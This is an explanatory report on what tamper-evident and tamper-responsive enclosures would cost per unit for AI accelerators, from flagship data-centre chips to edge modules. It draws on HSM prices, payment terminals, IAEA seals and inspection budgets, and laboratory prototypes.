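# What tamper-evident enclosures cost per unit, from flagship AI accelerators to cheap inference chips

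## What a tamper-evident enclosure is and why its cost differs between chips

A tamper-evident enclosure is a physical barrier around computing hardware that keeps detectable traces of any attempt to open or alter what is inside. Makers of cryptographic hardware have used protective enclosures for decades, mostly to guard small processors that hold secret keys. Several researchers now propose using them for AI accelerators, which are chips, or boards built around them, that run the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The enclosures would help outsiders verify a company's or state's promise to use its accelerators only in certain ways. Outsiders could check the promise against records that the hardware produces, but those records are weak evidence if the owner could have rewired the hardware first.

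A tamper-evident enclosure can add proportionally more to the price of a cheap chip than to that of an expensive one. A $100 enclosure would add a third of one percent to the price of a $30,000 accelerator but would double the price of a $100 chip. A small, cool chip needs less metal and plumbing than a large, hot one, but the tamper sensor needs much the same circuit either way, and a testing laboratory has no reason to charge less because the chip is cheap. The share of the cost that is fixed therefore matters, especially to anyone considering making enclosures compulsory.

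### Five classes of hardware

Accelerators differ by a factor of several hundred in the heat they give off, and they are installed in very different places. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the heat from a single Nvidia B200, among the most powerful accelerators, at up to 1,200 watts. The other power draws below are rough orders of magnitude. "Inference" means running a trained model.

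| Hardware class | Main use | Power draw | Size and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship data-centre accelerators | Training the largest models and running them for many users | Around 1,000 watts per chip | Large packages on dense boards, several to a server, in purpose-built data centres |
| Mid-priced cards | Inference, graphics, smaller training jobs | Up to a few hundred watts | Plug-in cards in ordinary servers and workstations |
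| Cheap inference chips | Inference only | A few watts to a few tens of watts | Small chips on small cards, in PCs, modest servers and appliances |
| Edge modules | Inference beside a camera, motor or sensor | A few watts to a few tens of watts | Palm-sized computers inside robots, vehicles and factory machines |
| Boards carrying many small chips | Many small inference jobs at once | The sum of the chips, often tens to hundreds of watts | Full-sized cards in servers |

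An edge module does more than run a model. AMD's product brief for its Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 describes chips that prepare the incoming data, run the model and process the result on one device. Such a device connects to cameras, motors and networks, and each connection needs an opening in the enclosure. Boards with many small chips form a separate class because one enclosure around the board protects every chip on it, which spreads a cost that would be too high for any one chip.

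Most proposals concentrate on data-centre hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), would put governance mechanisms mainly on specialised data-centre chips, with limited ones on consumer GPUs if export rules come to cover those. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors. They argue that monitoring known facilities can stay workable even if an agreement lowers the threshold of computing power it covers, provided, among other conditions, that it applies only to AI accelerators, since older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security. They also expect enforcement to get more expensive as the threshold falls, because more actors become able to break the agreement.

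### Leaving traces, fighting back, and the option in between

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) uses "tamper-resistant" for hardware that is difficult to modify and "tamper-evident" for hardware that nobody can modify without leaving signs. It uses "tamper-proof" for a theoretical device that nobody could modify without destroying it, though other writers use the term more loosely for any strong enclosure.

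Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the enclosures. CNAS considers it potentially sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible, and Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for verification, meaning checking claims about what an accelerator has already done. Inspecting a random sample can be enough. If an owner has secretly opened 1 percent of a large fleet, an inspector who examines 300 enclosures at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one that was opened. If the traces are visible only half the time, examining 600 enclosures gives the same assurance. An imperfect seal can therefore still be useful. Petrie and Aarne make roughly this point about Cold War seals, which people can apparently defeat, but probably not on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without getting caught.

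The size of the sample hardly depends on the size of the fleet. That favours data centres, where hundreds of enclosures stand in one building, over edge devices, where three hundred modules may sit in three hundred different vehicles. Sampling fails where an attacker needs to alter only one device. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a single modified piece of hardware lets an attacker get inside the trusted boundary of a whole group of chips and read large amounts of sensitive data.

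Evidence of tampering does not stop an owner who doesn't mind getting caught, such as a state that has decided to leave a treaty and can break the enclosures open and carry on computing. The proposals therefore call for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which senses an intrusion as it happens and reacts. A typical design runs a fine conductor through the walls and continuously measures its resistance or capacitance, which a drill or probe would change. Erasing the keys and data is enough to keep secrets, but to stop the owner from using the accelerator afterwards, the enclosure has to disable it permanently. Petrie and Aarne discuss doing this with capacitors that send a destructive surge through the chip, microscopic one-time switches that leave it inoperable, and even small charges of a heat-producing material called nanothermite. The enclosure also needs a battery so that its sensors keep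 working when someone disconnects the power. A false alarm is very expensive because it can destroy a working accelerator.

The physically unclonable function (PUF) lies in between. It is a secret key derived from the random physical features of an object and lost if the object is damaged. In an enclosure, the key could come from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh embedded in the wall. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer reconstruct its key, sign certificates or decrypt its data. A PUF needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensing reacts in closer to milliseconds, so a fast attack might get through.

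Using a PUF to stop an accelerator from running is harder still. Something the chip needs to work, such as its firmware (the low-level code that operates it), has to be encrypted under the lost key. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock every device, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. A PUF alone can therefore protect secrets well and make certificates trustworthy, but it is a weak way to stop a determined state from using the hardware.

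Researchers disagree about how much protection to require, and the choice affects the cost. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that enclosures should be tamper-evident rather than completely tamper-proof, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify nuclear material. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want enclosures that could resist highly motivated states. Ansari's standard seems more attainable for now. Petrie and Aarne themselves think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and the development project they outline starts with tamper evidence. Relying on tamper evidence, however, creates an ongoing need for inspectors.

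### What goes inside the box

An enclosure on its own can show only whether someone has interfered with its contents. The proposals therefore add a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor inside the enclosure that monitors the accelerator and certifies how its owner used it. For example, it could sign a statement that training a certain model took less than a given amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model.

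Designers also have to choose the enclosure boundary, which can surround a single chip, a board, a server tray, a rack, or even a whole data centre, the extreme case Petrie and Aarne mention. A barrier around a single chip leaves an attacker little surface to work on, but it has to be designed for that particular chip. Trays and racks come in standard sizes, so a larger enclosure is probably quicker to design, and its cost is spread over more accelerators. But a larger enclosure is also more likely to contain an accelerator that needs repair, and a single successful break-in exposes every accelerator inside.

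An enclosure can hold many chips. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors and encrypts the data on every connection between them. This encryption protects data on the wires but leaves no mark when somebody opens the rack.

### Where the money goes

The cost of a tamper-evident enclosure is made up of one-off engineering, materials, electronics, cooling, assembly, lost repairs and inspection. These depend on different features of the hardware, so the total varies a lot from chip to chip.

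One-off engineering covers design, testing and certification. A manufacturer pays for it once per design, so $2 million comes to $2 per unit over a million units and $200 per unit over ten thousand. This cost per unit depends on the number of units rather than the price of the chip, so it may be low for a cheap chip that sells in the millions. But edge modules come in many shapes, and a new shape may need a new enclosure and new tests.

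Electronics such as sensors, a battery and the circuit that reads a PUF also cost about the same per enclosure, whichever chip is inside. The guarantee processor's cost depends partly on the chip, because the processor has to keep up with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 main processing blocks of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but a slower accelerator could use a less powerful guarantee processor.

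Material and assembly costs depend mostly on the size of the box. Cooling costs depend on how much heat has to cross its walls, which gives small hardware a real advantage because heat is a serious problem at 1,200 watts but a minor one at five. An operator who may not open a sealed unit has to discard working parts along with the broken one, so the cost of lost repairs rises with the value of the contents. Inspection costs recur for as long as the agreement lasts and depend on how many sites the inspectors have to visit and how far apart those sites are.

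### Cost burden and break-even price

A simple sum puts most of this together. Let F be the one-off cost and N the number of accelerators built to the design. Let B be the cost of building one enclosure, n the number of accelerators it holds, and R the cost of inspection and lost repairs per accelerator. The added cost per accelerator, c, is then

c = F/N + B/n + R

The cost burden is this added cost, c, divided by the accelerator's price, p. The break-even price is the accelerator price at which the burden equals the largest acceptable burden, b, so it is c/b. With an added cost of $100 and an acceptable burden of 5 percent (Petrie and Aarne's rough guess for hardware under regulation), the break-even price is $2,000. The burden would be too high for accelerators cheaper than that.

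The cost of lost repairs complicates this because it rises with the accelerator's price. Suppose it is a fixed share s of that price, and the remaining costs, k, do not depend on the price. The break-even price becomes k/(b − s). With k at $100 and b at 5 percent, losing 2 percent of the accelerator's value to missed repairs raises the break-even price from $2,000 to about $3,300. If the loss is 5 percent or more, no price is high enough. The price of a flagship accelerator therefore easily covers the fixed costs, but whether it also covers lost repairs depends on how often things break and who may fix them.

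### What there is to go on

The best evidence would be a price list for accelerators with and without enclosures, but none exists because, as of December 2026, nobody mass-produces tamper-protected accelerators. The first will probably be tamper-resistant versions of AMD's Versal edge chips, which AMD announced in November 2026. According to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* (2026), AMD bonds a second piece of silicon full of sensors to the back of the main chip, and the device won't start if someone tampers with that layer or removes it. AMD expects the first samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

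These are edge chips, which is a little surprising because one would expect such hardware to bear the cost least easily. The reason is that the customers work in defence, critical infrastructure, networking and finance, and many already build their own protection from enclosures and extra chips. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that this adds cost and design complexity. The announcement gives no price, but each protected chip has an ordinary counterpart with the same footprint already on the market, so comparing the two prices should eventually give a fair idea of what chip-level protection costs. The comparison will be imperfect because the protected versions also add new cryptographic features.

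Enclosures for data-centre accelerators are further off. According to a job advertisement by Jonathan H, the start-up TamperSec develops physical enclosures for AI hardware and was hiring engineers to design and prototype them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) still list TamperSec's approach among proposed solutions. The nearest product on sale is probably a protected server, the ENFORCER SRX1 from Private Machines. HashiCorp, whose key-management software works with it, lists it as a cloud server with level 4 certification, the highest grade under FIPS 140-2, the US standard for cryptographic hardware.

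The rest of the evidence is indirect. It comes from protected devices built for other purposes, laboratory prototypes, design studies that set cost targets, and calculations from the price of parts, each biased in a different way. A cryptographic module gives off far less heat than a flagship accelerator, so its enclosure avoids the hardest engineering problem, but small production runs and customers who pay well for security raise its price. A prototype can show that a sensor works without showing what each unit would cost in volume production. Policy proposals have contributed little on this point. Ansari complains that they invoke hardware mechanisms without assessing whether anyone can build them, or at what cost.

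## Costs seen in protected devices and inspection systems already in use

Hardware security modules (HSMs) are sealed computers that store cryptographic keys and use them without revealing them. Banks use HSMs to check card PINs, and the organisations that vouch for secure websites use them to sign certificates. A typical HSM costs tens of thousands of dollars. Payment-card terminals contain similar tamper sensors and cost a few hundred dollars or less, so the sensors are probably not the reason HSMs are expensive.

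### How an HSM protects its keys

In a typical design, the keys sit in a battery-powered memory chip. The manufacturer wraps the circuit board in a mesh, usually a flexible sheet printed with fine conductive tracks, and fills the gaps with potting compound, a resin that sets hard and bonds to the mesh. Cutting through the resin is likely to break a track or connect two of them. A monitoring circuit detects the change and erases the keys. Other sensors track temperature and voltage, because a chip outside its normal range may behave in ways its designers didn't plan for. The battery also powers these sensors.

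Potting resin conducts heat poorly, and nobody can repair a board buried in it. These drawbacks are tolerable in an HSM because it gives off little heat and its owner can keep a second one with a copy of the keys.

False alarms also cost less with an HSM than with a self-disabling accelerator. According to *Tamper Protection*, a page from Thales, one of the largest HSM makers, a Luna module that detects tampering locks itself until the appropriate authority clears the event or someone resets the module. This works because the owner wants the protection and can usually tell whether an alarm was genuine. Under an AI agreement, the owner is the one suspected of tampering, so someone else would have to judge the alarm, perhaps after travelling to the site.

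### What the certification levels require

The US standard FIPS 140-3, which replaced FIPS 140-2, has four levels, whose physical requirements are summarized by the testing laboratory atsec (2019). Level 1 requires only production-grade components. Level 2 adds an opaque covering and evidence of tampering. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or coating that prevents direct probing, and covers and doors that trigger a response when the module detects tampering. Level 4 requires a complete envelope that detects and responds to tampering, and protection against deliberately induced faults.

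The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters for cost. At level 3, a designer can put switches where the box opens and rely on strong walls elsewhere. Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure, according to *Physical Security*, AMD's white paper on the standard, so every cable and cooling pipe has to pass through a wall fitted with sensors. At level 3, the manufacturer can also either build in protection against extreme temperatures and voltages or show by testing that they don't compromise the module. Level 4 requires the built-in protection.

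Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes level 4 as the only level meant for places where physical security cannot be guaranteed. Utimaco sells HSMs, so it has an interest in saying this, but the description fits AI verification, where the suspected party controls the building that houses the accelerators. A purely tamper-evident enclosure of the kind Ansari favours is formally closer to level 2, which needs no battery or sensors. But it would have to reveal tampering much more reliably than level 2 requires, which could offset some of the savings.

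### What certified products cost

The reseller CDW offers one of the fastest Thales network HSMs for $38,786 (*Thales SafeNet Luna Network Hardware Security Modules A790*). ChannelOnline's *Products*, a catalogue for US state and local buyers, gives a list price of $30,450 for a slower model, the S700, and those buyers pay $28,927.50. Both are flat boxes that take up one slot in a server rack.

These prices include much more than an enclosure. The same catalogue lists another Thales product, the CipherTrust Manager K470, which manages keys for a large organisation, at $49,980. It costs about $20,000 more than the S700 even though it has no HSM inside, so buyers are evidently paying a lot for software and support. Speed probably adds to the price too. A Thales brochure lists the A790 at 10,000 signatures a second with a common type of key, compared with 1,000 for the slowest model in the same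 series.

The protected part is also smaller than the box. Thales (2025), in a document written for a security evaluation, describes the Luna K7 module as a device that customers can use alone or inside the network HSM. Entrust builds its nShield appliance in a similar way. The outer case has a removable lid with a seal and tamper switches, and baffles behind the air vents, but Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* places the level 3 boundary at the internal module, so the outer box can have ordinary vents. This arrangement would be harder to use for an accelerator that needs most of the cooling in its server, because the protected part would itself produce most of the heat.

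IBM's 4770 is probably a closer physical match for an AI accelerator. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* describes an HSM on a plug-in card, the same format as many mid-priced AI cards, built around a chip IBM designed. *Certificate #4558*, from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the certification programme, puts the card at level 4 of FIPS 140-2 and expires on 21 September 2026. IBM does not seem to publish a price. Its *Order 4770 HSM* offers the card as a feature of IBM mainframes and Power servers, and as a separate product for suitable x64 servers. A level 4 envelope around a plug-in card is therefore an established commercial product, but this card does not have to get rid of several hundred watts of heat.

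HSM makers have little reason to sell an unprotected version, since an HSM's purpose is protection. That rules out comparing protected and ordinary versions of the same product, which AMD's planned edge chips should make possible.

### ENFORCER, a computer inside a level 4 enclosure

Most HSMs run only cryptographic software, but the ENFORCER from Private Machines, a small company in Brooklyn, puts a general-purpose computer inside the enclosure. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021), issued for a single computing blade called the ENFORCER R1, describes a level 4 enclosure that immediately erases its secrets when it detects physical tampering. According to CyberSecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER*, a directory entry, the SRX1 server contains several of these blades, and the company originally developed the system for the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The enclosure therefore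 surrounds each blade, although marketing material often describes the whole server as certified.

The certificate also lists four hardware versions, with codes such as X10SDV and M11SDV that appear to match compact server boards from Supermicro. Processors on those boards draw from roughly ten watts to about a hundred. If the match is right, Private Machines has removed tens of watts of heat, and perhaps a hundred, from a level 4 enclosure. That would be enough for edge modules and cheap inference chips, but far short of the 1,200 watts of an Nvidia B200.

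Private Machines does not seem to publish a price for the ENFORCER, so the product is better evidence of feasibility than of cost. It does show how long certification can take. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the R1, from a database that tracks security certificates, records the blade on NIST's list of products in process for at least 215 days, from October 2020 to May 2021. It spent 81 of those days waiting for a review and 99 in "coordination", when NIST and the laboratory settle open questions. The laboratory's own testing took additional time.

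Certification also expires. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* lists the blade's certificate as ending on 23 May 2026, five years after NIST issued it. A successor, the R2, was awaiting FIPS 140-3 review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for that model. For AI accelerators, "one-off" costs would therefore recur with each new design, and leading manufacturers now release a new generation every year or two. A seven-month queue would take up much of a chip's time as a flagship. Regulators could shorten the queue or certify one enclosure for several chips, but sharing an enclosure works only if the chips have similar shapes and cooling.

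### Payment terminals, the cheap end of the range

Card terminals have to protect PINs and keys from anyone who can get hold of one, including shop staff and thieves. The payment-card industry's standard for them, PCI PTS (PIN Transaction Security), requires a terminal to detect physical intrusion, stop working immediately and erase its sensitive data. Evaluators find the easiest attack they can and score it by the time, skill, knowledge and equipment it needs. The terminal passes only if the score is high enough.

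A typical terminal has switches that detect when someone opens the case, conductive meshes over the parts that handle PINs and keys, and a small battery that keeps the sensors running. An HSM has much the same components, but a terminal's mesh usually covers only a few parts instead of the whole device.

The terminal figures here are rough orders of magnitude. Simple card readers retail for less than $100 and full terminals with a screen and printer for a few hundred, and manufacturers ship at least tens of millions of devices a year. Payment companies sometimes sell readers below cost because they earn fees on each transaction, so the retail price is not a strict upper limit on the cost of the parts. Still, a $60 reader also contains a processor, a radio, a rechargeable battery and a case, so the tamper protection can hardly account for more than a few dollars of the price.

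If a mesh, switches, battery and monitoring circuit cost $10 for a palm-sized device, they would add 4 percent to the price of a $250 edge module, which is within the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne suggest for regulated hardware. They would add 20 percent to the price of a $50 inference chip. The guarantee processor would add to these costs, and an edge module may cost more to enclose than a card reader because it has more connections.

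Card terminals also face a different threat. Criminals attack them to make money, so protection can succeed by making the attack unprofitable. A state that wants to hide a training run may be willing to spend far more on opening a device than the device is worth. The price of a card terminal therefore reflects only the cost of protection against thieves. An enclosure that has to withstand an intelligence agency could need a denser mesh, more sensors and much more testing.

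### Why one device costs five hundred times as much as another

The S700's list price is about 500 times that of a $60 card reader. Differences in production volume may explain less of this gap than one would expect. The $2 million assumed earlier for engineering, testing and certification comes to 20 cents per unit over ten million card readers, $400 over 5,000 HSMs and $2,000 over 1,000 HSMs. Even $2,000 is under 7 percent of the S700's price. One-off costs would have to be around $30 million for a run of 1,000 units to explain the whole price.

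Size explains some of the rest, since an HSM maker may have to cover a whole card, while a terminal maker covers a few square centimetres. But printed mesh is an ordinary product, so if the mesh in a terminal costs about a dollar, one with fifty times the area should cost tens of dollars in similar quantities. Small production runs and hand assembly would raise that, perhaps to hundreds of dollars.

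Heat explains almost none of the difference, because neither device produces much. Certification adds more cost through delays and the design constraints of the higher levels than through fees per unit, at least for products that sell in the thousands. The rest of the difference probably comes from software, support, faster processors and the profit that a specialised supplier can earn from banks and governments. An AI developer buying a hundred thousand identical enclosures would not have to pay for most of that, so HSM prices are likely to overstate the cost of the parts that HSMs and AI enclosures share.

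### Seals in nuclear safeguards

Tamper-evident enclosures need inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with comparable seals. Its safeguards agreements allow it to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors seal containers, critical equipment and the agency's own instruments, then return months or years later to see whether anyone has opened them.

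*Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training presentation from the US weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, describes the main types of seal and gives the yearly use of each. Those figures are old, and the agency has since begun replacing some of the seals. The prices below come from an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, based on interviews with Sandia researchers.

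| Seal | How it works | Where inspectors check it | Approximate price | Yearly use, as of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | A wire loop closes inside a copper and brass cap with unique markings | IAEA headquarters in Vienna | $1 for materials | 18,000 |
| Adhesive label | The label shows damage when someone removes it; for use up to 24 hours | On site | Low | 12,000 |
| Cobra | A fibre-optic loop produces a unique pattern of light | On site | $100 | 1,200 |
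| Electronic, such as VACOSS | A battery-powered fibre-optic loop records each opening and closing | On site or remotely | A few thousand dollars | 1,500 |

A seal's price is a poor guide to its strength, which also depends on the container, how carefully people attach and check the seal, and what the attacker can do. The price also leaves out the labor of inspection. To check one of the metal seals, an inspector has to cut the wire and bring the seal back to Vienna, where someone opens it and compares the markings inside with an earlier picture. Heidi Smartt, one of the Sandia researchers, told Nuclear Engineering International that examining the returned seals takes about two IAEA staff.

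In 2023 the IAEA's safeguards department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions, or about €224,000 per staff member. At that rate, two people examining 18,000 seals a year cost roughly €25 per seal, many times the price of the metal. The €25 probably overstates the cost of laboratory work, because the average per staff member includes equipment and travel, but it leaves out the inspector's time on site.

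The agency has responded by buying a better seal, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has a unique etched pattern. An inspector photographs the pattern with a special reader and compares it with reference pictures on the spot. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, IAEA staff members Enders, Baird and colleagues expected field checks to give faster results and possibly reduce costs. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the new seal is gradually replacing the metal one. For AI enclosures too, it would probably be worth paying several dollars more for traces of tampering that an inspector can read in a minute.

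Based on the budget figures above, each day in the field costs the agency about €13,000 on average, so an electronic seal that costs €3,000 would pay for itself by saving about a quarter of a day. Cancelling a visit would save less than the average suggests, because the agency would still have to pay analysts and laboratories, but over a seal's life of several years the savings would still far exceed its cost. An AI enclosure with a guarantee processor already contains most of what an electronic seal needs, including power, a network connection and a key for signing reports. Inspectors could read most of the enclosures remotely and visit a few to check that the reports are accurate.

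The same IAEA report gives an availability above 99.9 percent for its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems in the field, counting failures against total uses. That is very good for a few thousand instruments, but in a fleet of 100,000 enclosures, a failure rate of 0.1 percent a year would still leave 100 cases a year to explain, and a tamper-responsive design might already have destroyed the accelerators.

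### Walls, rooms and the number of things to check

The price of a seal doesn't include the container, which Sandia, in its presentation, calls equally important and says has received too little attention. As of 2013 the IAEA had approved one design of tamper-indicating cabinet for instruments, and inspectors had to consider its coatings, surface finishes and welds as well as its seal. Nuclear containers are harder because facilities choose their own, so there are many types. AI hardware has the same problem. A standard enclosure for standard racks would let inspectors learn one set of surfaces, whereas edge modules in hundreds of shapes would need many reference records and perhaps several inspection methods. Sandia has since made experimental seals and enclosures from cheap materials that turn brown where they are damaged, but it has not commercialised them.

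Existing inspections are small by the standards of AI. The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports more than 24,000 for 2025, along with nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states. The largest AI data centres each hold more than 100,000 accelerators, so sealing every accelerator in one of them would take several times as many seals as the agency checks worldwide in a year. Checking only a sample of the seals would reduce the work, as would putting more accelerators in each enclosure. At 72 accelerators per rack, 100,000 accelerators would need only about 1,400 rack enclosures.

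The IAEA's 2025 report presents laser curtains, which detect intrusions into a whole storage area, as an efficient alternative to sealing each cask of nuclear material. By the end of 2024 the agency had installed them at five facilities in four states. The method suits casks that nobody needs to touch for years. But technicians enter data centres often, and a curtain around the hall would register every visit, so inspectors would also need cameras or records of what each visitor did.

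### What an inspection costs per accelerator

The IAEA's 2023 figures allow a crude estimate of what a whole inspection system costs. The department carried out 3,136 field verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field, or between four and five days per verification. Dividing the full €190 million by the number of verifications gives about €60,000 each. That figure includes satellite images, laboratory analysis and the evaluation of whole states, and an AI inspectorate might need more or less of such work.

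If an inspection of AI hardware cost the same €60,000, it would add 60 cents per accelerator in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators. In a server room with 100 accelerators, it would add €600 each, around 2 percent of the price of a flagship chip but more than half the price of a $1,000 card. In a factory with ten edge modules, it would add €6,000 per module. An inspectorate would not visit every factory, and a local official with a camera would be far cheaper than an international team. But even at a hundredth of the cost, the visit would add €60 per module, several times the $10 assumed for its sensors.

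Being scattered therefore raises the relative cost of inspecting hardware more than being cheap does. Ten thousand cheap inference chips in one building may cost less per chip to inspect than a handful of flagship accelerators in a university basement. Owners could do some of the work themselves. IAEA practice has allowed a facility's operator to attach or remove a seal, but not to do both to the same seal. A similar rule could let manufacturers or repair shops close an AI enclosure without an inspector present. For widely scattered devices, remote reports would probably have to replace most visits, which would make the cheapest purely passive enclosures unattractive for the cheapest chips.

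### The step up to kilowatt chips

The card terminal makes it reasonable to expect that tamper sensors for small, cool devices made in large numbers will cost dollars or tens of dollars. A flagship accelerator poses problems that did not arise with any of these products. Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that works with both air and liquid cooling without significantly obstructing heat flow. They also want it to fit common racks, leave the links between accelerators about as fast as before, and either permit maintenance or let the system keep running when some parts fail.

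The difference in data traffic is as large as the difference in heat. The A790 produces 10,000 signatures a second at 256 bytes each, or about 2.6 megabytes a second, which a single thin cable can carry through the enclosure wall. The links between Nvidia B200 accelerators carry up to 1.8 terabytes a second for each chip, roughly 700,000 times as much. Those links need many more conductors, and each has to pass through the wall without leaving a gap an attacker could use, unless the designer makes the enclosure large enough to hold the whole group of accelerators.

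In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported work on a proof of concept with a target cost of less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements, so the target doesn't establish what a fully secure enclosure would cost. For flagship accelerators, the sensors are likely to be a small part of the cost. The uncertain costs are those of getting a kilowatt of heat and terabytes of data through the enclosure wall, and of discarding expensive hardware that nobody is allowed to open and repair.

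## Laboratory prototypes and what they measured

Researchers have tried to replace the specially made mesh of an HSM with parts that any electronics factory can supply. Published papers describe three designs in detail: a flexible cover that generates its own key, a radio that detects changes inside a computer case, and a coarse mesh that spins. None of the teams published a full bill of materials, and nobody mass-produces the designs. The papers show what size of hardware each sensor can protect and roughly which costs grow with that size.

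### A cover that generates its own key

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes a protective cover that needs no battery. The team's envelope from the year before also needed no battery, but it required a customised manufacturing process. The newer cover uses flexible circuit board, which many factories produce.

The cover contains two layers of crossing conductive tracks, 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart. Each crossing forms a capacitor whose capacitance depends on random manufacturing variations. A circuit under the cover measures 256 groups of about 1,800 crossings each and turns the results into a key, which makes the cover a PUF.

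The cover combines a PUF with active sensing. When the device starts, the circuit checks for broken or short-circuited tracks before it derives the key. It keeps measuring while the device runs, and the device erases its secrets at any sign of intrusion.

The test cover measured 14 by 14 cm and was a quarter of a millimetre thick. The team designed it to detect holes of 0.3 mm or more and aimed for security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one level below the best HSMs. They made 115 covers, compared their electrical properties, and carried out physical attacks and environmental tests. They consider the results to support the design. A sample of 115 is large enough to measure how much the capacitances vary but too small to establish a low failure rate, because even with no failures the true rate could be as high as 2.6 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

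The key sets a minimum size for the cover, because a small cover contains less randomness. The circuit compares neighbouring groups in pairs, which cancels variations that affect the whole sheet. Let σ be the standard deviation of a group's capacitance and Δ the smallest difference the circuit can measure. Each pair then provides

log₂(√2 · (σ/Δ) · √(2πe))

bits of randomness. With σ at 7.7 femtofarads and Δ at 1 femtofarad, that comes to about 5.5 bits per pair, or 704 bits for all 128 pairs.

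At the same density, a 128-bit key needs at least 36 cm² of cover, a square 6 cm on a side. A palm-sized edge module has room for that, though the practical minimum is larger because correcting for measurement noise uses up some of the randomness. A fingernail-sized cover of 2 cm² would provide only about 7 bits, enough for 128 different keys. A designer could use smaller groups of crossings, but they would vary less and so need more precise measurement.

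Immler and colleagues give no price for the cover. Its cost probably rises faster than its area, because a single break or short circuit anywhere makes a cover unusable. If 5 percent of the 14 cm covers were faulty, about 40 percent of covers with ten times the area would be. Some manufacturers offer tracks a quarter as wide as the 0.1 mm ones the team chose for its first test, but the team avoided finer structures because they reduce the yield and raise the cost.

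Doing without a battery also saves money on shipping. A battery-backed HSM has to monitor itself from the moment it leaves the factory, and heat or vibration in transit can set off a false alarm. Manufacturers therefore typically send these modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. An enclosure with a PUF can ship switched off in an ordinary box, a saving that would matter for an order of 100,000 accelerators.

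The main worry is that the cover changes with age. CCC's *Physical unclonable functions* (2019), a conference talk by a doctoral researcher working on such enclosures, lists ageing and sensitivity to the environment as drawbacks that need additional measures. If the capacitances drift too far, the device loses its key even though nobody has tampered with it. An accelerator heats up and cools down with every job, which might be hard on such a cover.

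### Radio sensing inside a whole case

A mesh protects only the surface it covers, so a large box needs a lot of it. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) instead placed two antennas inside a closed metal case and sent signals between them at 2 to 9 GHz. Reflections off the walls, boards and cables create a pattern specific to that case and its contents. The system stores this pattern as a reference, repeatedly measures it again, and raises an alarm when the average difference from the reference exceeds a threshold.

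To test this, the team had a robot lower metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box 60 cm long, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. A working server is harder to monitor, because its parts absorb radio waves and its fans and temperature keep changing the radio pattern. The team therefore ran a server measuring 45 by 76 by 9 cm for ten days, switching its processors between idle and full load, and repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm.

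With a costly laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With two commercial radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108, or 77 to 92 percent. Before the test, the system identified which frequencies fluctuate in normal use and excluded the worst 30 percent.

These rates apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. If every position outside that part counts as a miss, the cheap chips' detection rate across all 170 positions where the needle could enter is only 53 to 64 percent. The team's remedy is to add antennas, so the cost of radio sensing depends more on how many corners the antennas can't reach than on the area of the case.

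Neither system raised a false alarm, but only because the team set each threshold high enough to exclude every normal reading in the same data. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be consistent with one every three or four days. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of servers raise a false alarm each year would take about 300 server-years without a false alarm, such as 300 protected servers running for a year. The servers could do useful work during the test, but it would delay the product by a year. The test would also have to cover shipping, humidity and vibration, which the ten-day experiment did not.

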